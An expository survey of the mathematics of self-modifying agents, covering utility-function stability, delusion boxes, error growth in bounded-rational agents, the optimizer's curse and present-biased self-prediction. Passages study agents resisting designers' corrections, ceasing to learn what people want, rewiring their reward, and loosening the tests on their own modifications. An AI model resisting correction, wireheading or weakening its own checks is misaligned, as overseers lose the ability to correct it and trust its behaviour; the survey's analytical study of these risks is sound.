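Suppose that a patch makes the robot play perfectly except after one strange opening, after which it would earn nothing forever. The robot assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to meeting this opening at the next step. Installing the patch therefore lowers expected utility by $0.9 \times 0.0001 \times 6 = 0.00054$. Even this small loss is enough for the robot to reject the patch, because it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

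The theorem holds only if an optimal policy exists. This isn't obvious, because there are infinitely many policies and each might be slightly worse than some other. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists by removing the self-modifications from a plan and looking only at the remaining moves. In their model, the agent's perceptions and utility depend only on its moves in the world, so a fixed policy that makes the same moves has the same value as the self-modifying plan. An earlier theorem guarantees that a best fixed policy exists, and an agent that follows it and always chooses to keep it is optimal.

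This also means that the agent can't gain anything by modifying itself. An optimal policy already gives the best move for every history, so a self-modifying plan can at most match it. A real program might modify itself to compute faster or save memory, but this model puts no limits on time or memory. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that has no need to improve, and it leaves open how an agent should weigh a useful upgrade against the risk of losing its goals.

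Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well, because the realistic formula is expected utility by the original function, with the effects of changes taken into account. It is less obvious that good choices carry forward. The original policy chooses only the first action, and after that each policy picks the next. Yet a long chain of different programs can keep pursuing the same goal without anyone checking it against the original.

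The agent may still change its utility function if doing so ties with keeping it. For example, the robot might adopt a function that gives every outcome half its old score, which is harmless because the same moves are best under both functions. Everitt and colleagues don't build a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, because it might deter useful changes, such as a rewrite that lets the agent find the same moves in less time. Their theorem shows that the original utility function is stable, in the sense used here, without a penalty.

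The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always chooses the best option. The proof gives no guarantee for an agent that sometimes chooses an option slightly below the best.
- The agent knows what each change would do. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* makes a similar point informally: agents that choose actions by their consequences will protect their utility functions if they understand how their code relates to events in the world, but less advanced ones may not know which changes lead to which outcomes.
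- Neither the environment nor the utility function responds to self-modifications as such. This is the assumption of modification-independence, and it excludes rivals who read the agent's code, as well as goals about the agent's own goals.
- The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. The robot might install a successor that plays terribly in any game where the robot has given away its queen on move two. The robot never does this, so the flaw costs nothing. If a hardware fault made that move for it, the theorem would no longer protect it.

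### A stable utility function can still be the wrong one

The chess robot refuses to set its utility function to "always 1", but it could still alter the chess program to send the maximum reward after every move. Because its utility function is the reward it receives, this would maximize its utility without changing the function, and the robot would no longer have a reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rule this out.

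Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite what it perceives before it perceives it. They argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this and $\bar{r}$ its average reward without the box. By using the box the agent expects more than $P$ per step. Without it, the agent expects less than $P\bar{r} + (1 - P)$, even if it assumes a perfect reward wherever there is no box. Using the box is therefore better at the latest when

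$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

For a robot that earns 0.6 a step by honest play, this threshold is about 0.71.

In an earlier paper, Orseau and Ring let the environment read the agent's code. Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the code as well. At each step the agent proposes the program it will run next, and the environment returns the program that actually runs, which may differ. To score an action, the agent works out what the returned program would do, so Everitt and colleagues class this approach with the realistic formula.

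In this setting the agent dies if something else replaces its code. Ring and Orseau consider a case with only two possible programs, the original agent and a simpleton that always gets zero reward. The original agent can use the delusion box to give itself full reward, so its reward is then 1 exactly when its code is intact. They conclude that the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. They present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" and don't claim full proofs, but the reasoning here is simple enough to be convincing.

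Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to avoid the delusion box. The agent learns a model of its environment and computes utility from the state of the world according to that model, instead of directly from what it perceives. In one of his examples, the agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next value of a true-or-false variable. By watching the variable, it can predict the value with certainty on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If it overwrites its own observations, it can no longer follow the variable and its average drops to 0.5, so it has a reason not to overwrite them.

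Hibbard then asks whether such an agent might modify its utility function so that delusion becomes attractive again. His answer, Proposition 4, is that it won't, assuming that the discount factor is constant, the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to do better after at least one possible observation. But the agent's own policy can choose any combination of move and next policy that the other policy could choose at that point, and by definition it chooses the best one.

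Everitt and colleagues describe Hibbard's result as weaker than theirs. Hibbard shows that *one* optimal policy never modifies itself, while they show that *every* optimal policy makes only harmless changes. Hibbard has his agent stay as it is when options tie, because he sees no reason to spend effort on a change that brings no improvement. The rule is sensible, but it hides whether the agent understands the danger of modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees every self-modification as a tie, so the rule keeps it safe despite its ignorance.

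The rule would probably protect a real ignorant agent less well than one in the model. In the model, an agent can take any action in the world without changing itself, but some real actions also change the agent. Suppose a rover can save an hour by taking a route over rocks that will damage its computer. An ignorant rover counts the hour saved but not the damage, so it sees a strict improvement and takes the route.

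Hibbard also considers whether the agent would modify its beliefs. The agent has to compare models of the world on past observations, because if it used its present model to evaluate another, it would be judging the other model's predictions by its own. This comparison is ordinary learning and doesn't require self-modification. He adds that the agent's model of the environment should include its own hardware, so that it can evaluate upgrades. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* develops this suggestion. An agent considering an upgrade can't simulate in real time what it would compute with greater resources, so it learns a model of its own calculations from experience and uses that to judge future improvements.

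### Resistance to correction

Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist changes to its utility function even if the designers specified it incorrectly and later want to correct it. Suppose the designers want the chess robot to give up some wins so that it can teach beginners, and that this would reduce its utility, measured by its current function, from 0.6 to 0.2 per step. The correction would lower the value of its future from 6 to 2, so the robot would accept any loss of utility smaller than 4 to prevent it.

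This warning is not one of the paper's theorems. In the paper's model, only the agent can change its utility function, so it has nobody to resist. But if the agent can influence whether someone else makes the change, then under the realistic formula it has the same reason to prevent that change as to avoid making it itself.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to stop learning. Some designs let an agent revise its utility function as it learns more about what people want. If each revision replaces the function the agent uses to judge the future, a realistic agent will see the next revision as a loss. Everitt and colleagues expect it to modify itself so that it no longer learns what people want.

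Designers sometimes make an agent explore by choosing some actions at random, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. These random choices usually lower the agent's expected utility under its current beliefs, so it may rewrite itself to stop making them. If the robot wrongly believes that a certain opening always loses, it could remove the routine that occasionally makes it try that opening, and would then never discover its mistake.

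## Small errors in choosing among changes

A perfect optimizer rejects even a patch that lowers its expected utility by 0.00054, but no real robot compares options that finely. If the chess robot's choices can fall short of the best by as much as 0.01, it might install that patch, meet the one strange opening that the patch handles badly, and earn nothing from then on. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied how such errors can add up when an agent can rewrite itself. In the worst case, a small error in choosing grows exponentially from step to step until the agent achieves nothing. Small errors in what the agent knows about its goals or environment don't grow like this.

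### Four imperfect agents

Tětek and colleagues keep the model of Everitt and colleagues, including modification-independence, and study four kinds of agent, each with one flaw:

- An *epsilon-optimizer* sometimes chooses an option whose expected utility is up to $\epsilon$ below the best available.
- A *misaligned* agent chooses perfectly, but by a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to $\epsilon$ at each step. The correct one is the function its designers wanted it to have.
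- An *ignorant* agent chooses perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to its next percept are off by up to $\epsilon$.
- An *impatient* agent chooses perfectly, but its discount factor $\gamma$ is smaller than the correct one, $\gamma_*$.

The damage at step $t$ is the difference between what the agent could still achieve from that step on and what it will achieve. This loss isn't discounted for the steps that have already passed, so a loss of 1 at step 45 is as bad for someone at step 45 as a loss of 1 at step 1 is for someone at the start.

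The table gives each agent's maximum possible loss when the discount factor is 0.9 and the error is 0.01. For the impatient agent, the correct discount factor is 0.91, and $k$ (about 6.6) is the number of steps over which its own discounting halves the weight of a utility. No agent can lose more than 10, because no policy is worth more than that.

| Agent | Bound on the loss | Step 1 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
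|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-optimizer | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Misaligned | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ignorant | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Impatient | about $\frac{2\gamma_*^{k} - 1}{1-\gamma_*}$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The misaligned agent can overrate the policy it picks by up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so it can lose up to 0.2 in total. It loses the full 0.2 if one action is truly worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99 and always takes the worse one.

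The ignorant agent can also err in both directions, and its forecasts get worse the further ahead it looks. Suppose it earns 1 per step until something breaks, and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and another has a 2% chance of causing a breakdown, but the agent believes each has a 1% chance. If it always takes the risky action, it loses about 1.5.

The impatient agent does worst when choosing between utility now and utility later. With a discount factor of 0.9, it values 1 unit of utility per step for the first 6.6 steps the same as nothing for 6.6 steps and then 1 unit per step forever, so it may choose the first option. With the correct factor of 0.91, the second option is worth about 0.84 more.

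These three bounds stay the same at every step. A perfect optimizer with slightly wrong knowledge picks the policy that is best according to that knowledge, and so do the successors it installs. If one agent has all four flaws, Tětek and colleagues show that the bounds add together. The epsilon-optimizer has the best guarantee of the four at step 1 but has no guarantee by step 67.

### Why errors of choice can grow

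The proof for the epsilon-optimizer is short:

1. Suppose that the policy in force at step $t$ will lose $\delta$ in expectation, counted from step $t$.
2. Counted from step 1, the same loss is only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ after discounting.
3. The agent's first choice falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$. This includes everything that follows from the choice, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ can't be more than $\epsilon$.
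4. Therefore $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. It is also at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, since the agent can't lose more than everything.

If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bound is zero at every step, which recovers the theorem about perfect optimizers. For any positive error and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound doubles about every 6.6 steps, so making the agent ten times more accurate delays the worst case by only 22 steps. A larger discount factor helps more. With a factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the maximum is 100, and the bound doesn't reach it until step 918.

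Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that loses almost as much as the bound allows. Suppose that at each step the chess robot can either win a game, for a utility of 1, or resign, for a utility of 0. It follows a series of policies, one per step, each of which installs the next. The first 66 play to win, and from step 67 on they all resign. Counted from step 1, the loss is $0.9^{66} \times 10 = 0.00955$, which is less than 0.01, so an epsilon-optimizer may adopt the first policy. At step 45 the robot is still winning every game, but its discounted future utility is already 0.98 below the maximum.

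This robot's self-model is perfect, and it could predict from the start that it will resign every game from the 67th on. Its utility function is also self-consistent, because no replacement would win more games. But the function isn't stable, because the robot's successors eventually stop pursuing it.

The bound applies only to the average over the histories that the agent expects, so an unlucky agent can lose everything much sooner. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, a rare signal has a probability of 0.001 at the first step, and the robot installs a successor that resigns forever if the signal appears. Counted from step 1, the expected loss is $0.001 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 0.009$, which an epsilon-optimizer may also accept. But if the signal appears, the robot has lost everything by step 2.

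Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent without self-modification stays within $\epsilon$ of the best at *every* history. Without this assumption, a robot that can't modify itself could lose just as much, because a fixed policy of winning 66 games and then resigning would look equally good at step 1. The assumption fits an agent that runs the same decision process afresh at each step. At step 67, such an agent would see that it would lose 10 by resigning and would play on. A self-modifying agent can decide at step 1, when the mistake still looks small, what it will do at step 67, and by then it no longer has the process that would have caught the mistake.

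### How much the result should worry anyone

The exponential loss is a worst case, in which the robot makes the largest error allowed, all of it on one disastrous plan. Tětek and colleagues studied random errors for two of the other agents. In their examples, which show smaller losses than the worst case, an agent whose utility function has random errors of 0.01 loses 0.05 on average, and one whose beliefs have random errors of that size loses about 0.11. They have no such result for errors of choice. They suspect that the loss would grow similarly under many realistic models of error, and they defend studying the worst case because designers of powerful systems want guarantees.

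The loss is also tiny when measured by the agent's own utility function. Someone who really cares about the 67th game only a thousandth as much as the first has lost almost nothing. The result matters if designers care about later steps as much as earlier ones but chose the discount factor for convenience, for example because planning for the distant future takes too much computing. In that case the discount factor contributes to the problem, and Tětek and colleagues note that adjusting it can sometimes improve the overall guarantee.

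The more serious gap for an agent with an imperfect self-model is that the bounds cover ignorance about the environment but not about what a change will do to the agent itself. The ignorant agent always gets exactly the policy it names. If a breakdown in the environment ruins its prospects, it still does as well as any agent could in its new situation, so the bound at later steps stays at 1.65.

A change that damages the agent without its knowledge is different, because the successor then chooses badly in any situation. Suppose the robot believes every patch is safe, but 1 in 100 overwrites its utility function. The robot's estimate of the risk from each patch is off by only 0.01, but after 67 patches, the chance that it still has its original utility function is $0.99^{67}$, or about 51%. A perfect optimizer would run the same risk, so the reassuring results about errors of knowledge don't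 carry over to errors about oneself.

An agent that knows it is inaccurate might be more cautious about rewriting itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this open, but they point out that in their model the knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would make errors of the same size when reasoning about its inaccuracy.

### Picking the highest of many estimates

Tětek and colleagues don't specify where errors of choice come from. One likely source is the agent's estimates of what each change is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its estimate was too high, so the highest estimate tends to overstate the option's value.

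Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option is. Since the truly best option's estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is, on average, either right or too high.

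The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose the options are all equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. If three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.54, a figure Smith and Winkler (2007) gave in a correction to their paper, which had originally reported 0.22. In that case, someone who picks the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time.

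Now suppose the robot knows exactly how well it does as it is, and it considers ten changes that are each truly 1 unit worse than staying the same. Its estimates again have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Any one change looks better than staying if its error is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten looks better is

$$1 - 0.841^{10} \approx 0.82$$

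So the robot makes itself worse 82% of the time. If it met ten new changes like these every month, it would lose about 0.8 units a month on average. This loss grows only in proportion to time, but unlike the worst case of Tětek and colleagues, it doesn't require an unlucky combination of errors. If all ten estimates shared the same error, the chance of the robot making itself worse would fall back to 16%, because there would be only one error that could mislead it instead of ten.

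A self-modifying agent is especially prone to this because it usually knows more about its current performance than about a replacement's. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online post about Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box has an almost exact label that reads 50. Nine other boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels are very unreliable, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets about five fewer coins than the box marked 50 holds. For an agent, staying as it is corresponds to choosing the box with the reliable label.

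### Shrinking the estimates or demanding a margin

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one believed about the option before estimating it. This shrinks the estimate towards the prior. Suppose the robot's prior is that changes are 1 unit worse than staying on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates also have a standard deviation of 1, so the robot moves each one halfway towards −1. An estimate of 0.54 becomes −0.23, and the robot rejects the change. Only an estimate above 1 still looks like an improvement, so the chance that at least one of the ten bad changes passes falls from 82% to 21%.

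The drawback is that the robot needs a good prior. Ben-Haim asks where it would come from, and several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* had the same worry. If the robot wrongly believed that changes are 1 unit *better* on average, it would accept any estimate above −1. Then 99.9% of the time, at least one of the ten bad changes would pass, so the robot would do better with no prior. Past changes can supply a prior for routine patches, but the robot has no track record for a kind of change it has never tried.

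Statisticians who analyse randomized experiments have the same difficulty when they report the best of many treatments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes Bayesian methods as arguably even more sensitive to the prior when the result was selected, and proposes shrinkage that adapts to each experiment. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), the right correction also depends on its purpose, since choosing the best option and accurately predicting its value are different tasks. The robot mainly needs to choose well, but it also needs an accurate value if it has to decide whether a change is worth making.

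The other remedy is to accept a change only when its estimated gain exceeds a set margin. If no estimate is off by more than $e$, the agent can at most overrate one option by $e$ and underrate the other by $e$, so the estimated difference between them is off by at most $2e$. With a margin of $2e$, the agent therefore never accepts a change that makes things worse. Under this rule, the robot would never have started on its series of 67 policies, since none was better than the one before.

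The margin makes the agent turn down real improvements. It is certain to accept a change only if the true gain is more than $4e$, because the estimate might understate the gain by $2e$. The rule also requires a limit on the size of the errors, and normally distributed errors have no limit. In the example with ten changes, a margin of 2 units reduces the chance of accepting a bad one from 82% to about 1.3%. But a single change that is truly 1 unit better would pass only 16% of the time.

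### When a change affects how the agent learns

A margin is useful only if the agent knows how large its errors can be for every change it might consider. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when this is possible for a program that learns from examples and can change how it learns. For example, the program might learn to predict whether a chess position is won or lost. Its true error rate is the proportion of new positions it would get wrong. It can only estimate this rate, using positions whose outcome it already knows.

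At any time the program can express some set of prediction rules, and a self-modification can enlarge this set. Wang and colleagues group all the rules the program could ever express into one family and measure its flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. If a family can label a set of examples in every possible way, one of its rules will fit them perfectly even if the labels are random, so a good fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new examples.

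Their first theorem is that the family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever process generates them. The VC dimension has to be finite for the whole family because a program that moves through endlessly many sets might eventually express any rule, even if each set contains a single rule and so has a VC dimension of zero.

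Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts numbers into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. The program raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever that increases its utility on the examples it has. A higher degree never makes the best available fit worse, and a polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on ten different numbers. If the utility function also rewards flexibility, the program will keep raising the degree, and unless the degree is capped, the VC dimension will grow without limit. This can happen even if the program requires a proof that each change will increase its utility, because the proof concerns utility on the examples it has, which can rise while its predictions for new examples get worse.

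To prevent this, they propose a "Two-Gate" rule that combines a margin with a cap. The program sets aside some validation examples that it doesn't train on, and it accepts a change only if two conditions hold:

- The error rate on the validation examples falls by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest gap between the measured and true error rates for any rule in a fixed family, and $\tau$ is an extra margin.
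- All the rules that the program can express after the change belong to that family, whose VC dimension is at most a chosen cap.

The gap $\varepsilon_V$ holds with a high probability that the designers choose. When it holds, every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$, which limits the number of changes. For example, if the program starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the program can accept at most 20 changes.

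The rule also deals with the optimizer's curse. Because $\varepsilon_V$ covers every rule in the family at once, the program can pick the best-looking change and reuse the same validation examples, provided that it fixed the family and the margins before seeing those examples. A more flexible family needs a larger margin. Halving the margin $2\varepsilon_V$ takes about four times as many validation examples.

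These results are narrower in scope than those of Tětek and colleagues, because they concern only the accuracy of predictions and assume that examples come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that acts on the world changes what it will see next, so analyzing it would require different mathematics. An infinite VC dimension removes only the guarantee, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern learning programs often do far better than such worst-case theory would predict.

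The rule can protect the program only as long as the program keeps it. An agent that can modify anything about itself can also modify the test it applies to modifications, and it may have a reason to, since a looser test would allow changes that look profitable. Wang and colleagues suggest making the test unchangeable, having something outside the agent enforce it, or requiring every change to the test to pass a further test. The last option leads to a regress because the further test also needs protection, and they don't claim to have solved it.

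## Wrong predictions about one's future self

Any test an agent applies to a change to itself relies on a forecast of what the agent will be like afterwards. The theorems about realistic agents and the bounds of Tětek and colleagues assume that this forecast is correct. In practice, an agent could be wrong about what a change does or about what its later self will choose.

### Misjudging what a change does

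Some invented numbers show how much a misjudged risk can cost. The chess robot considers ten patches, one after another. Each makes it 10% more efficient, which multiplies the value of its future by 1.1 if its goal survives. Each also has a 15% chance of corrupting its utility function, and a robot with a corrupted function achieves nothing by the original one. The robot believes that the chance is only 2%. As a multiple of its present value, it expects the ten patches to leave it with

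$$(1.1 \times 0.98)^{10} \approx 2.1$$

but the true figure is

$$(1.1 \times 0.85)^{10} \approx 0.5$$

The 0.5 is only an average. The robot has about a 20% chance of ending up with 2.6 times its present value and an 80% chance of ending up with nothing.

The robot could have avoided this even with an inaccurate estimate. A patch is worth installing only if the risk is below $1 - 1/1.1$, or about 9.1%, so any higher estimate would have made it refuse. It used the realistic formula and picked the option that scored best, but the risk estimate it put into the formula was too low.

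The robot would notice and undo many other faults in a patch. If a patch slowed down its search for good moves, the successor would still want to win, so it would notice its results falling and restore the old version. A corrupted goal is different because the successor uses that goal to decide whether anything needs repair. A successor that wants to play as many games as possible would play fewer if it went back to caring about winning, so it keeps the corrupted goal. Everitt and colleagues expect realistic agents to resist correction in this way, and here the goal they would predict the agent to keep came from a faulty patch.

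The successor may compare its code with the old code and see that a fault changed its goal. Knowing this gives it no reason, by its present goal, to change back. It might also learn that patches are riskier than its predecessor thought, and it would then guard the new goal more carefully than its predecessor guarded the old one.

A robot that still has its original goal will find only harmless patches in its history, because if any patch had changed the goal, a robot with a different goal would be reading the record. Ten harmless patches in a row are about four times as probable if each patch has a 2% risk of changing the goal as they are if the risk is 15%, so the record makes the robot more confident in its mistaken estimate of 2%.

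An unpatched copy with the power to restore the original could make the repair. But the robot has to arrange this in advance, and it would use the same false estimate to decide how much to give up for it. In this example, the robot would give up at most 2% of its present value for each patch to have a copy that caught every corruption, although such a copy would be worth 15%.

### Mispredicting what one will choose

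Economists have a simple model of people who misjudge their own later choices. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), Robert Strotz in the 1950s and Robert Pollak in 1968 set out two extreme assumptions about someone whose preferences will change. A *sophisticated* person knows what her later selves will want, while a *naive* person believes they will want what she wants now.

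The change in preferences comes from a bias towards the present. On date $t$, the person values her future at

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

where $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. With $\beta = 1$, this is the constant discounting of the earlier sections. With a smaller $\beta$, preferences shift as dates arrive. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. In February almost everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 comes, most people put the work off. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1, the two options weigh 3.5 and 4 in February, and 7 and 4 on April 1.

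Each later self is therefore like a successor with a slightly different utility function, even though nobody has edited the agent's code. To decide whether to put something off until next week, the agent has to predict what next week's self will do.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's main example, a woman has to write a report during one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so missing them would lower her utility by 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report is the same whenever she writes it. She has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a $\delta$ of 1, and each Saturday she can only decide whether to write it that day.

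- *Without any bias* she would write it on the first Saturday and pay 3.
- *If she is sophisticated*, she works backwards. On the third Saturday she would wait, because 8 now is worse than half of 13 later. On the second Saturday she would therefore be choosing between 5 now and half of 13, and she would write the report. Knowing this, on the first Saturday she compares 3 now with half of 5, and waits. She pays 5.
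- *If she is naive*, she compares 3 now with half of 5 and waits, sure that she will write the report next week. The next week she compares 5 with half of 8 and waits again. On the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13 and waits once more. She pays 13.

Most people are probably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) calls someone partially naive if she knows she will be biased but underestimates how much. She acts on her true $\beta$ today and expects her later selves to act on a higher value, $\hat\beta$. She is sophisticated if $\hat\beta = \beta$ and naive if $\hat\beta = 1$.

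Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture notes, works out the four Saturdays for every $\hat\beta$ from 0.5 to 1:

| Believed bias $\hat\beta$ | Forecast for second Saturday | Forecast for third Saturday | When she writes the report | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.615 | Write | Wait | Second Saturday | 5 |
| 0.615 to 0.625 | Wait | Write | First Saturday | 3 |
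| 0.625 to 1 | Write | Write | Fourth Saturday | 13 |

If $\hat\beta$ is above 8/13, she wrongly expects to write the report on the third Saturday, because 8 is less than $13\hat\beta$. If $\hat\beta$ is still below 5/8, she also correctly expects to wait on the second Saturday, because $8\hat\beta$ is less than 5. She therefore thinks that waiting now would mean missing the third film, and since half of 8 is more than 3, she writes the report at once. She would have done the same without any bias, but here she does it only because she doesn't realize she would wait again on the third Saturday. Once $\hat\beta$ reaches 5/8, she expects to write the report on the second Saturday, so she waits. When that day comes, she expects to write it on the third, so she waits again, and she ends up missing the film worth 13.

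Overestimating her later self-control by 0.11 makes no difference to her, an error of 0.12 leaves her 2 better off, and an error of 0.13 leaves her 8 worse off. You can't tell from the size of an error in a self-model how much harm it will do, or whether it will do any.

Predicting one's own behavior correctly can also be a disadvantage. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, the person has a coupon for one of the same four films, which are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Without any bias, she would wait for the last one. If she is naive, she plans to wait for it too, but on the third Saturday she prefers 8 now to half of 13 and uses the coupon. If she is sophisticated, she knows she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would choose 5 over half of 8. She foresees that as well, so on the first Saturday she chooses 3 over half of 5 and sees the worst of the four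 films.

A sophisticated agent that could rewrite itself would do better. On the first Saturday it would value a successor fixed to wait for the last film at half of 13, which is more than 3, so it would install that successor and get 13. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that naive people have no use for such commitments, because they expect to behave well anyway. A naive agent with the same power over its code would therefore leave it alone and get 8.

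### Small errors in chosen situations

Sarver proves that for any given list of costs and rewards, a person whose estimate $\hat\beta$ of her own bias is close enough to the true $\beta$ behaves exactly as she would with correct foresight. But how close it must be depends on the list, and for any error, however small, there is some list for which it is disastrous.

His method for constructing one works with a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a $\hat\beta$ of 0.51. Suppose a task takes 1 unit of effort in the first week, the effort grows by a factor of 1.98 each week, and the deadline is in the eleventh week. Putting the task off for a week always looks slightly better, because half of 1.98 is 0.99. But the person thinks she will do it next week, because $0.51 \times 1.98$ is about 1.01, so she expects further delay to look slightly worse to her then. She believes this every week until the deadline, when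 the task takes about 926 units of effort. With correct foresight, she would have done it in the first week with 1 unit.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove similar results for tasks without a deadline. For each task, there is a longest delay that a person would accept today rather than do the task now. If she underestimates by even one period the longest delay her later selves will accept, she puts the task off forever, because at every date she expects a delay just short enough to accept.

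They also found that adding a better option can leave someone with nothing. Suppose an agent choosing upgrades has a $\beta$ of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of 0.99 per month, and wrongly expects to have no bias next month. A small patch costs 10 to install and then brings 2 a month forever. Installing it is worth 168.2 to the agent now and 167.5 next month, so the agent would install it now. Now suppose a full redesign is also available, which costs 100 and brings 10 a month. It is worth 791 now and 793 next month. The agent drops the patch in favour of the redesign, then puts the redesign off for a month for an apparent gain of 2. It makes the same decision every month after that, so it never gets the benefit of either upgrade.

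These examples are designed so that a tiny error matters. Most situations aren't, but another agent may deliberately create one that is. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lenders who compete for borrowers with a bias towards the present. The lender offers a loan with a cheap, quick repayment schedule and a large penalty for falling behind. A borrower who overestimates her self-control even slightly expects to repay quickly, but when the time comes, she takes the slow schedule and pays the penalty.

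In a simple version, the burden of repaying an amount $x$ at one date is $x^2/2$, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A sophisticated borrower takes a loan of 2 and repays 1 at each of two dates, so her net benefit is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$. Any other borrower takes a loan of 3, expecting to repay about 1.73 at the first date and nothing at the second, for a net benefit of 1.5. In fact she repays 1 at the first date and 2 at the second, so her net benefit is $3 - 0.5 - 2 = 0.5$, whether her $\hat\beta$ is 0.501 or 1.

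The benefit falls suddenly from 1 to 0.5 because the lender designs the loan around the borrower's actual later choice. At the repayment date the two schedules are equally attractive to her, so even the slightest overestimate of her self-control makes her predict the wrong one. Underestimating it does not harm her in this model. Heidhues and Kőszegi show that if the law forbids large penalties for deferring small amounts, borrowers who are nearly right about themselves lose less, since a small error then changes what they repay only slightly.

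An agent's own search for improvements could have a similar effect without any lender. If the agent compares thousands of possible changes and picks the one with the highest forecast, it will tend to pick one whose high forecast depends on its mistakes about itself. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but the errors here come from a persistent false belief, so averaging more estimates won't remove them.

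### Drift by approved steps

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an agent that ends up with a goal it would never have accepted at the start. Gandhi would refuse any amount of money to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. Someone then offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be almost completely peaceful and could give the money to charity, but then he gets the same offer again.

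The original Gandhi might be content to take five pills and stop at 95% of his pacifism. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be content with 90%. If every Gandhi accepts a successor up to five points below himself, Gandhi will eventually kill people. Each Gandhi approves of the pill he takes, but the original Gandhi wrongly believes that he will stop after five.

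A realistic agent with a correct forecast would count the later pills among the effects of the first. Suppose the offers end after 100 pills, and that Gandhi, however many he has taken, would willingly take up to five more but would rather take none than six or more. A Gandhi who has taken 95 will take the last five. A Gandhi who has taken 94 knows that one more pill would lead to all six, so he stops. A Gandhi who has taken 88 also stops, because one more pill would lead him to 94. The same reasoning gives a stopping point every six pills, down to 4. The original Gandhi therefore takes four pills and keeps 96% of his pacifism, without promising anything.

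Now suppose he believes that his later selves will accept only four more pills, when they will really accept five. He then expects them to stop at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 95. However many pills he has taken, the next stop he expects is at most five away, so he always takes another and ends up taking all 100. An error of one pill is enough to cause this, just as an error of one step is enough to make people put off a task forever.

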